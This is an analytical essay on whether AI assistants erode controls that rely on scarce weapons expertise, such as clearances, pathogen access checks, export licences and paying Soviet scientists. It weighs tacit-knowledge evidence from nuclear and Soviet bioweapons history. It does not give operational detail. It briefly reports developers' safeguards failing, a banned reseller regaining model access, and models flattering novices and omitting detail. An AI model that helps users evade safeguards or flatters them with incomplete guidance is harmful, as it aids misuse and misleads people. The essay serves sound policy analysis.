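# Do AI assistants weaken controls that depend on few people having dangerous expertise?

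## What personnel-based controls are and what they assume

Personnel-based controls are rules and programmes that limit dangerous expertise by screening, restricting, watching or employing the people who have it. Governments run them alongside controls on materials and equipment, mainly to slow the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A physicist needs a security clearance to read a warhead design, and a microbiologist must pass an FBI records check to work with anthrax. A university may need a government licence before its staff teach certain techniques to a foreign engineer. In the 1990s the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not work for a hostile state.

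These controls have little in common legally, but the reasoning behind them is much the same. A control on people is worth having if few people have the expertise, if an outsider who wants a weapon needs help from one of them, and if someone has a fair chance of noticing when the outsider tries to recruit one. AI assistants bear on all three assumptions, because someone who would once have had to find a willing expert can now ask a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the answer may be good enough. How much that matters depends partly on the control, since different controls rely on these assumptions in different ways.

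### Security clearances

The control that covers the most people is the security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, an agency opens the case, investigators look into the applicant's background, and officials weigh the findings. More than 100 departments and agencies take part, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. A single agency does about 95% of the background investigations. The legal basis of the present system is Executive Order 13467 (2008), which, as amended, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for overseeing it.

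The vetted group for security clearances, meaning the people the control screens or watches, is very large. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance on 1 October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access to classified information. Newer figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for cleared workers, put that department's total at roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access. The two totals don't show a trend, because the departmental count includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and it omits four intelligence agencies, according to the notes to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly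 Progress Report* (2026).

Very few of the millions of people with clearances could help anybody build a weapon. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, puts the number of fully fledged American nuclear weapons designers at the height of the Cold War at 50. That figure leaves out machinists and assemblers, who had scarce skills of their own. The national laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, so designers would have been very hard to replace.

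The system assumes that the knowledge worth protecting is held in classified files and by cleared people, so an outsider has to get one of those people to talk. It also assumes that a cleared person who becomes a security risk will show some sign of it. Agencies used to reinvestigate their staff at intervals, but since the early 2020s they have largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag new information between reviews. This vetting covers only people who already have access, so it doesn't apply to someone who works out the same information from public sources, with or without a model's help.

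### Checks on people who handle pathogens and nuclear material

A second group of controls restricts access to dangerous materials. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, a laboratory may not give anyone access to a listed agent until the government has approved that person (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*, 2005). The FBI runs an electronic records check on each applicant to see whether any of the USA PATRIOT Act's grounds for exclusion apply.

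This vetted group is small. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 approved people and 230 registered organisations. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people. The most common reason, which applied to seven of the 18, was that the person was in the country unlawfully. An older official page, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, describes the aim as keeping the agents away from people "who might intend to misuse them". A records check can only partly achieve this, because someone with bad intentions but no disqualifying record will pass.

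The nuclear programmes examine a person's life much more closely. The Department of Energy's scheme, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, covers posts that give access to nuclear explosives or to the most sensitive quantities of weapons-usable material, and some others where one person could do unacceptable damage. Holders of these posts need a high-level clearance and a new certification every year, which involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, with random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. They must also report worrying behaviour in their certified colleagues. Officials resolve any doubt against the individual. Before proposing a new post for the programme, a manager must consider whether physical or administrative safeguards could make the designation unnecessary, which tends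 to keep the group small.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) governs a parallel scheme in the armed forces. More than 12,000 Air Force personnel were in it in 2012, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program*. Bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running it that year, or about three hours per person. Members have to tell their unit about matters as private as a pending divorce.

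These checks assess whether people with access to dangerous material are law-abiding and, in the nuclear case, sober and steady, but they don't test what those people know. They therefore rely on access being scarce, so that an outsider needs help from someone who has it. Good advice from a chatbot doesn't provide access, but it can matter a great deal if it points to a route that avoids the access controls, or if it lets a person with access do alone what would otherwise have taken several people.

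### Limits on teaching and technical help

Governments use export law to control the transfer of both technical data and expertise across borders. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the rules distinguish technical data, such as manuals or drawings, from knowledge and technical assistance, the expertise that people carry in their heads.

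The United States and the United Kingdom control transfers of technical knowledge in different ways. In the United States, releasing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the company or university may need a licence for it. British export law, which rests on the Export Control Act 2002, depends mostly on where the recipient is rather than on nationality. The government's guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, explains that reading a controlled document to someone overseas by telephone counts as a transfer and needs a licence. Technical assistance for a foreign weapons of mass destruction programme also needs a licence. For foreign research students already in British laboratories, the United Kingdom relies mainly on its visa system. Under the Academic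 Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign nationals must obtain a certificate before they begin postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects.

British law exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. These exemptions are a sensible concession to academic life, but they also show that the drafters assumed a weapons programme could not get far on published material and would need unpublished details or personal instruction, which they took to be scarce. The historical record partly supports this assumption. Bromley and Maletta find that transfers of data have often had limited effect without know-how, and that transfers of both often have even less effect without controlled goods.

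These are probably the weakest of the controls at detection. A conversation or an email leaves no clear physical trace, so Bromley and Maletta conclude that enforcement depends heavily on companies and universities policing themselves. This was already a problem when every transfer was between people.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay in civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind thousands of unsecured weapons and many weapons scientists without work. Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar Act that year, and the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme grew out of it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes the part of the programme that dealt with people, which gave grants to senior weapons scientists, opened up Russia's closed nuclear cities, and arranged partnerships between scientists there and Western companies. This was meant to remove the temptation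 for scientists to sell their expertise to any state that tried to recruit them.

These programmes depend on all the assumptions at once, more openly than any other personnel-based control. The scientists were limited in number and worked at known institutes, governments feared that aspiring nuclear states would badly want them, and a mass departure would have been hard to miss. No mass departure happened, but Carrigan also reports that the programmes made slow progress, so it is hard to judge how much credit they deserve.

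Unlike the other controls, this one offers scientists grants. The grants are worth funding only if the scientists would make a real difference to a weapons programme by working elsewhere. If a hostile state could get comparable help from software, the grants would still keep the scientists at home, but they would improve security less.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Much of this rests on the belief that the most valuable parts of knowledge do not travel well without people. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-20th-century Britain, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis recounts that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared the state planning of science and argued that a researcher's know-how was too personal for any state to possess. Yet governments went on to build security policy on the same property. If know-how leaves a laboratory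 only in somebody's head, a state can protect it by keeping track of the people who have it.

Carrigan quotes definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who studied the design of nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions "that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and send it in documents or files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people cannot transfer it effectively by wholly impersonal means.

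Physicists learned early that published knowledge was often not enough. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often failed to build one without somebody from Berkeley. Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Physicists learned this again with the atomic bomb. In a newspaper summary of their work for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff.

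There is an ambiguity in the definition of tacit knowledge, and for AI it matters a lot. "Has not been" and "perhaps cannot be" are different conditions. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because the one person who did so put it somewhere obscure. A more recent division takes care of this. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, draw on earlier taxonomies to distinguish the following kinds:

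- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could put into words, or already has, but that is hard to find in practice.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body: muscle memory and other skills that come from doing the thing.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team working together, and no single member has it in full. Parts of it may also be weak or somatic.

Iran's enrichment programme is an example of the weak kind. Carrigan writes that its engineers had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, but lost a number of machines, and probably weeks of work, to a small assembly mistake that they had trouble diagnosing. A sentence of advice from an experienced colleague would probably have solved the problem. Los Alamos, with its thousands of staff and many separate engineering problems, is closer to the communal kind.

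Some tacit skills are easy to acquire. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual laboratory techniques in days under supervision, or in weeks alone, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years. These are judgements from their own laboratory experience, and they wrote the essay to persuade readers that people overrate the barrier. Still, it is hard to dispute that a physical skill may be quick to learn, and the judgement that takes years to acquire may be unnecessary for a particular task.

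Tacit knowledge also doesn't stay tacit. Know-how was moving from people into equipment long before anyone could ask a language model for help. When the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis points out that laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

### AI assistants and uplift

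By late 2026 the leading assistants can explain technical papers, suggest why a procedure failed, and adapt general advice to the user's circumstances over a long exchange. With access to a computer, they can also write and run software, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers try to block dangerous requests but don't always succeed.

An assistant of this sort easily handles explicit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is likely to come next, since words are enough to convey it. The assistant can coach a user in somatic knowledge, but the user still has to practise. Communal knowledge is harder to assess. An assistant competent in many fields might stand in for absent colleagues, or a working team may know things that no collection of individual answers can replace.

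The usual measure of such help is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. A model can give a correct answer and provide no uplift if a search engine would have found the same thing quickly. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A novice, meaning a person with little or no training in the field, may gain a lot from an explanation that a specialist does not need, while the specialist may gain from advice that the novice could not use. High uplift does not imply success, because a model might double a person's chance of finishing a difficult task and still leave that chance very low.

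### Two ways for a control to lose force

People who say that AI weakens these controls may mean either of two things. One is that a control fails with the people it covers. For example, an approved scientist might deceive the vetters, or an employee who knows one part of a process might ask an assistant about the rest, when asking colleagues would have made them suspicious. The other is that the control works as well as before on the people it vets, but they become a smaller share of those capable of doing harm.

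A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that *N* people are capable, that *V* of these belong to the vetted group, that a fraction *p* of all capable people would misuse what they know, and that vetting misses a fraction *m* of the would-be misusers it examines. The expected number of dangerous people whom the control does not stop is then

*p*(*N* − *V*) + *pmV*.

*m* rises when a control fails among the people it covers, and *N* rises when more people become capable than the control covers. In an invented example, 60 people are capable, 50 of them are vetted, 2% of capable people would misuse their knowledge, and vetting misses one in ten of those. The formula gives 0.2 dangerous people outside the vetted group and 0.1 inside it. If AI then raises the number of capable people to 550 and nothing else changes, the figure outside rises to 10, while the figure inside stays at 0.1, which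 is all that perfect vetting of the original 50 could remove.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that people outside the group are as inclined to misuse as those inside, and it treats "capable" as a yes-or-no matter, when somebody with the know-how may still lack the materials. But it shows why a rising *m* and a rising *N* need different remedies. Better screening and closer supervision address a rising *m* but do almost nothing about a rising *N*, which requires control over something else, such as the materials or the models themselves.

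The controls were imperfect from the start in both cases. Klaus Fuchs worked inside the Manhattan Project and passed documents to the Soviet Union. A. Q. Khan worked at the European enrichment company URENCO, and Pakistan appears to have acquired its knowledge of enrichment through him, though Dennis, who gives this account, warns about the reliability of news reports. The Performance Accountability Council cites workers who abuse their access as a reason for vetting. In a supplement to its reports, the Council adds that continuous vetting keeps finding actionable information that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported.

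Official statistics do not show how many dangerous people vetting misses. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of its investigations. Its auditors later examined 305 statistics that officials use for oversight and found that 191 were inaccurate or incomplete. Those statistics cover matters such as processing times and the number of clearances, so the errors do not show that the investigations themselves are bad. But nobody has properly measured how much protection clearances provide, so any claim about how far AI has weakened them lacks a reliable baseline.

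## The case that AI assistants weaken these controls

The argument that personnel-based controls now give less protection rests only on what changes when a model can stand in for a scarce expert, so it can be made without knowing how much protection the controls gave before. Most people who make this argument write about AI safety and biological weapons, and they rarely discuss clearances or export licences. But if they are right, the assumptions behind those controls no longer hold.

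### How much know-how words can carry

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers' safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They fault the assessments for treating tacit knowledge as a requirement for making a biological weapon, which makes a model that only produces text look fairly harmless. They also fault them for relying on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that overlook how much a model could help both skilled people and beginners.

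The central step in Brent and McKelvey's argument is their definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, explains that they define it as knowledge people can't easily articulate, so anything that somebody puts into words stops being tacit. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and consider whether a model could give useful guidance on each. If words are enough for every element a project needs, a person can finish it without an apprenticeship.

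Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from material on the internet, and got past repeated problems by trial and error. Brent and McKelvey judge his task to have been more complex than the laboratory work they are concerned about. So a determined person can sometimes succeed without a teacher, but one success is little evidence of how often such people fail. The case also predates ChatGPT by more than a decade, so on its own it suggests that controls on people already had a gap rather than that AI created one.

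They discussed a demanding virology task with three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and found the guidance accurate. Those models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. However, accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that someone can complete an experiment. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that in a large laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage on the hardest measure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute this partly to mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

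Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, rejects the definition of tacit knowledge as a set of tips that somebody could write down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that some analysts use this definition to avoid the problem. She accepts that one kind of tacit knowledge fits the definition, but scientists also have habits that they are unaware of, and teams know things that no member could write down alone.

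MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition is ambiguous between know-how that nobody has yet written down and know-how that nobody can write down. Brent and McKelvey have a good case about the first kind, but for the second they also need to claim that a given weapon doesn't require it.

### Skills that take weeks and judgment that takes years

Jia and colleagues make a version of that further claim. They sort laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them, regardless of whether the skills can be put into words. A "protocol" here is a written laboratory procedure.

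| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Spotting common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

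Jia and colleagues argue that calling all laboratory skills "tacit knowledge" makes the easier ones seem as hard to acquire as the hardest. The easier skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international contest in engineering living systems. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices. But they say that the simplest kind of misuse needs only foundational skills, and conclude that relying on people's lack of laboratory experience is a weak security strategy. Their conclusion depends mostly on that premise, which a reader without access to detailed threat assessments can't easily check.

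If basic skills are enough, and more than 100,000 Americans acquire them each year, then most capable people were never in a vetted group, and controls on people were weak in biology before the first chatbot. AI can weaken only those controls that were still keeping some expertise scarce. That expertise is most likely the judgment described in the last two rows of the table, and models have improved quickly at it. By April 2025, a leading model had outscored most of the expert virologists who took a written troubleshooting test.

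The strongest version of the case needs both arguments. In that version, a beginner practises the skills that are quick to learn and asks a model about the decisions that used to require years of experience.

If that works, a control on people could lose force by four routes:

- An outsider gets an adviser without having to recruit anyone.
- More people outside the vetted group become capable.
- A project needs a smaller team.
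- Authorities get fewer chances to notice someone approaching an expert.

These can happen together, but each depends on different facts.

### An adviser without recruitment

A human expert can refuse to help, ask for money or call the police. Someone who consults a model avoids most of these obstacles and can keep asking. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the danger to technical support in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries less about fixed information than about a model that could guide an average person through a long process, correcting errors over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly contrasts models with websites, which can't help in real time when a reader gets stuck.

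AI assistants would most weaken licences for technical assistance and the grants that kept Soviet scientists at home, because both exist to stop experts from giving the kind of help an assistant could offer. But an assistant can substitute for an expert only if the user can get past the developer's safeguards or has a model without any, and if the advice is good enough for that user to act on.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that novices can meet the last condition. She argues that users without some grounding in the field can't tell good advice from bad, and recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols that a non-expert would miss. Even correct instructions need adapting to the local equipment and materials. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives her some support. It reported in early 2026 that, in developers' own tests from that period, models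 sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out detail.

Her objection is strongest where mistakes are slow to show. A user who can't judge advice can still try it, see that it failed and go back with the result, as people do with a broken computer. This is easy when a failure is obvious within minutes, but much less useful when a result takes weeks or a failed attempt looks successful. Better models make fewer errors, but users still need a way to find the ones that remain.

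### More capable people outside the vetted group

Most warnings about AI and weapons rest on this route. For example, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that approvals, clearances and long training kept the number of people with dangerous virology skills low, and that the few hundred virologists from top programmes have not wanted to start a pandemic. If models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of users, it argues, the chance of a deliberate release rises "by orders of magnitude".

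This is the case where *N*, the number of capable people, rises. In a second example with invented numbers, outsiders are more inclined to misuse than vetted people are. Suppose a vetted group contains 10,000 capable people, of whom one in a million is malicious. Outside the group are 10 million people, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious and 0.1% are capable. AI then raises the capable share among outsiders to 1%.

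| Group (all numbers invented) | Capable people | Malicious share | Expected number both capable and malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Outside, before AI | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Outside, after AI | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The vetted group contributes 0.01 to the expected threat both before and after AI, but the total rises about ninefold, from 0.11 to 1.01. The group's share therefore falls from about 9% to about 1%, although vetting works exactly as well as it did.

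The table assumes that malicious outsiders are as likely to be capable as other outsiders. Amodei thinks this has not been true. He writes that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. His main fear is that AI will break this correlation.

In the example, if malicious outsiders were a tenth as likely to be capable as other outsiders before AI, the outside figure would be 0.01, and the vetted group would account for half the threat. If AI then made 1% of both malicious and other outsiders capable, the vetted group's share would fall to about 1%.

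A smaller rise in capability would weaken the controls less. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If the capable share outside only tripled in the original example, the vetted group's part would fall to about 3%. But Anthropic's measurements concern the likelihood of success for someone who makes an attempt, and we can't infer from that how many people could make a serious one.

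Nobody has measured the numbers that matter most here:

- the rate of malice inside a vetted group or outside it
- the share of outsiders who were capable before AI, and the share who are now
- how far the people with the motive are also the people with the ability

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The "orders of magnitude" in the AI Frontiers article come from comparing the number of experts with the number of people who have access to a model, but having access doesn't make someone skilled. The same article says that freely available models could not yet let a user with no expertise create and release a lethal virus.

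Even if more people become capable of an attack, the number of attacks may not rise much. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, perhaps because almost nobody wants to commit one. Amodei considers a related point the best objection to his view. Biological weapons may infect the attacker and are hard to aim, and most disturbed people would fail to complete the months of careful work required, even with a model to guide them.

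He replies that some terrorists are patient and that a rare motive needs to appear only once. The arithmetic partly supports him. If only one malicious outsider in ten would persist, both before and after AI, both figures for outsiders fall to a tenth, but the second is still ten times the first. The PhD figures don't refute him either, because he expects people who complete a doctorate to be unusually harmless. His reply fails if the people AI newly makes capable are also the ones who give up, but no one has tested whether they are.

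The route also depends on AI helping novices more than it helps people who are already skilled. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled actors than about novices. The biology users that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. In the invented example, if AI made everyone who was already capable ten times as dangerous and added nobody new, the vetted group would still account for 9% of the threat. Vetting would then prevent ten times as much harm as before, which would be a reason to spend more on it.

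### Smaller teams

Each extra person in a secret project might refuse, talk or turn out to be under observation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member independently has a 10% chance of giving the project away. A team of ten then has about a 35% chance of staying hidden (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 73% for a team of three (0.9³). If a model replaces seven of the ten people, the chance of secrecy roughly doubles, even if screening of individuals works as well as before.

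The clearest evidence comes from software. Anthropic found individuals hacking multiple victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It also found a weapons group in Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers. In these cases, a model can do the work itself instead of telling somebody how to do it. The Yemeni group already had expertise and hardware, and its one known field test appears to have failed, so the case is better evidence that AI can reduce the size of a team than that it can replace the whole team.

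Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, extend the idea to states. They think language models may soon substitute for some of the skilled staff needed to design and conceal a nuclear weapon, and that in the worst case leading systems could rival whole design teams within a few years. They cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who is more optimistic about non-proliferation and suggests that states may struggle to adopt new technologies and fit them into a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog answer that commercial AI is so widespread that states probably already have people who can use it. That seems right about using the software, but Montgomery also doubts states' organisational ability, and a state with plenty of good programmers can still run its weapons programme badly.

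This route works only if a model can replace what the missing people contributed, including their communal tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up, and some past weapons programmes stalled because they lacked it. But a team of three has less to coordinate than a team of thirty, so it may need less of this knowledge. How much less probably varies greatly between writing guidance software and producing a weapon at scale.

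### Fewer approaches for authorities to notice

An outsider who tries to recruit an expert risks being detected even if the expert refuses. The expert may report the approach, a colleague may notice it, or an intelligence service may already be watching the outsider or the expert. Someone who asks a model instead doesn't have to approach an expert. This would weaken a control even where vetting works perfectly, because vetted people can report only approaches made to them.

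This is a loss only if authorities used to catch people this way. It is hard to know how often they did, because unreported approaches are hard to count. Some controls were already poorly enforced, as Bromley and Maletta found with those on transfers of technical knowledge.

Model providers may also notice suspicious work that experts no longer see. Anthropic describes finding six cases of conventional weapons work or related procurement and intelligence gathering among its own users, and five of worrying biological research. It banned accounts and shared some of its findings with governments and other companies. Investigators used to piece such weapons programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources. A conversation with a hosted model can leave a written record, which a private meeting with a bribed scientist usually does not.

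This is a strong objection, but it applies only to models that a company runs and monitors. Even with those models, the operator of a banned reselling service in one of the biology cases regained access within days. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without leaving any record with its developer. One of the weapons researchers in Anthropic's report was already running a separate model on an internal network. Closely monitored commercial assistants therefore seem to weaken these controls least, and capable open-weight models most.

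In the nuclear case, Allison and Herzog treat the problem as a race between concealment and detection. They define a Relative Advantage Index,

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

where *P* is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time *t* and *D* is the international community's ability to detect it. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, in the detectors' favour. Commercial demand pushes *P* up along a smooth curve that is steep at first, while *D* rises in steps, usually after a crisis. If *P* overtakes *D*, a secret programme is more likely to succeed. These starting values express a judgment that detectors are ahead today. Nobody measured them, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem and not as a forecast.

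Nuclear monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material, which usually requires large facilities or produces detectable emissions. This makes inspectors less dependent on reports from experts. Turning the material into a weapon is harder to detect because it can happen in small laboratories. If a state needed to recruit fewer specialists for that work, outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

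## The case that scarce expertise still protects

Whether a state could manage with fewer specialists depends on how much of their work other people can learn from words. Several sociologists, historians and biodefence scholars think outsiders have long underrated the skill involved, and that even very detailed documents have rarely replaced the people who wrote them. Most of their evidence predates language models, so it is good evidence of what documents can do but leaves open whether a program that answers questions is better than a document.

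### How people could forget a weapon

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the boldest version of the argument in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that people could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because designing them depends on tacit knowledge that decays without practice. If designers stopped work for perhaps two generations and trained no successors, that knowledge might disappear. People often say uninvention is impossible because the physics is in the textbooks, and MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that widely copied explicit knowledge would survive. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, included the erosion of tacit knowledge in his account of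 how disarmament could become irreversible.

Personnel-based controls can exploit the same weakness, by limiting who practises a skill and whom they teach.

Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, whose founders badly underestimated how many people they would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. It came to need many times that number, largely because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

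MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers relied on large computer simulations but would not use a new one until it had reproduced the results of past tests. They thought a prediction of a bomb's power was pretty good if the real figure was within 25% of it. They called the skill they needed beyond the simulations "judgment". One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

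The interviewees thought a physicist needed about five years to become useful as a designer and perhaps ten to be fully competent, which fits the ten years Dennis gives. Their estimates of the number of designers differ somewhat from his 50 but are also small. One remembered about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and a peak of 80 around 1976, and another put the late-1980s total at about 70.

The interviews also describe what happened when designers could no longer check their simulations against real tests. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left towards the end. Interviewees recalled that those who stayed, especially the younger ones, came to trust the simulations too much. A later test showed that the laboratories had seriously underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. These were trained weapons scientists using their own software,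 so a novice relying on a chatbot is probably less able to notice an error.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had reasons to stress their own importance. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a test ban. The designers had also worked mostly on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and judgment may matter less for a crude one. MacKenzie and Spinardi add in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that their research doesn't rule out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, which they say South Africa did to some extent.

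### Laboratories that had the documents

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, where cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Dennis takes this as evidence that capable professionals with full access to classified documents could still lack the skill to make a weapon.

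Ambition may also explain the failures, though. Livermore's designers deliberately tried something different from the Los Alamos weapons, with unfamiliar materials, and might have done better by copying the existing designs. It is therefore hard to tell how much a lack of skill contributed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi report that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, and they accept that this also counts against a strong version of their view. But those tests came after years of work. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, although much of the effort went into producing plutonium. Dennis cites, with caution, press reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed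 up Pakistan's own bomb.

This history is better evidence that the expertise was scarce than that controls on people kept it scarce. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, states have generally learned to design nuclear weapons without extensive personal contact with earlier successful teams. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, is the clear exception. The other states mostly had to recreate the skill, and they succeeded, so keeping experts away from them can at most have slowed them down.

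Dennis similarly calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", because it makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it. The delay gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure. On this view, AI assistants weaken personnel-based controls to the extent that they shorten this delay the way a recruited expert would.

### The second Soviet plant

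In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a biological case that gives some idea of how much time an expert can save. Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but took five years to produce the weapon.

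She gave more detail in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The plant's staff had 400 pages of documentation but tried for two years and failed, so they asked the weapon's designers to come and work with them. Production still took another three years, and the result differed from the original weapon. A smallpox weapon had similar problems when it moved to another facility.

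For the first two of the five years, the staff had documents but not the designers. For the last three, they had a visiting team of the designers, who knew the weapon best, but they still had to adapt the process to a different site by experiment. An AI adviser exactly as good as that team, available from the first day, would have saved at most two of the five years, or 40%, and probably less, since the staff must have learned something from their failures. A model could save more only if it were better than the designers at planning experiments and interpreting the results.

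This is probably the best evidence that restricting the movement of biological weapons experts is worthwhile, because a programme that couldn't bring in the designers might have stayed stuck longer. But it doesn't test any control, because the designers were helping another plant in their own country's programme and nobody was trying to stop them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about two other groups that had to learn weapons work. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk, who needed about five years to learn the work even with trainers from an existing weapons facility. American weapons scientists, who began without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. The gap suggests that teachers save a great deal of time. But the programmes differed in many other ways, and the American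 scientists were relying on memory, long afterwards, to judge when they had known enough.

### Why she thinks instructions are not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the "de-skilling" story, in which each new technology makes biological weapons easier for untrained people to develop. She traces the story to the 1980s and says people have told it about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now tell it about AI. Her objections are independent of one another, so an AI assistant might overcome some but not others.

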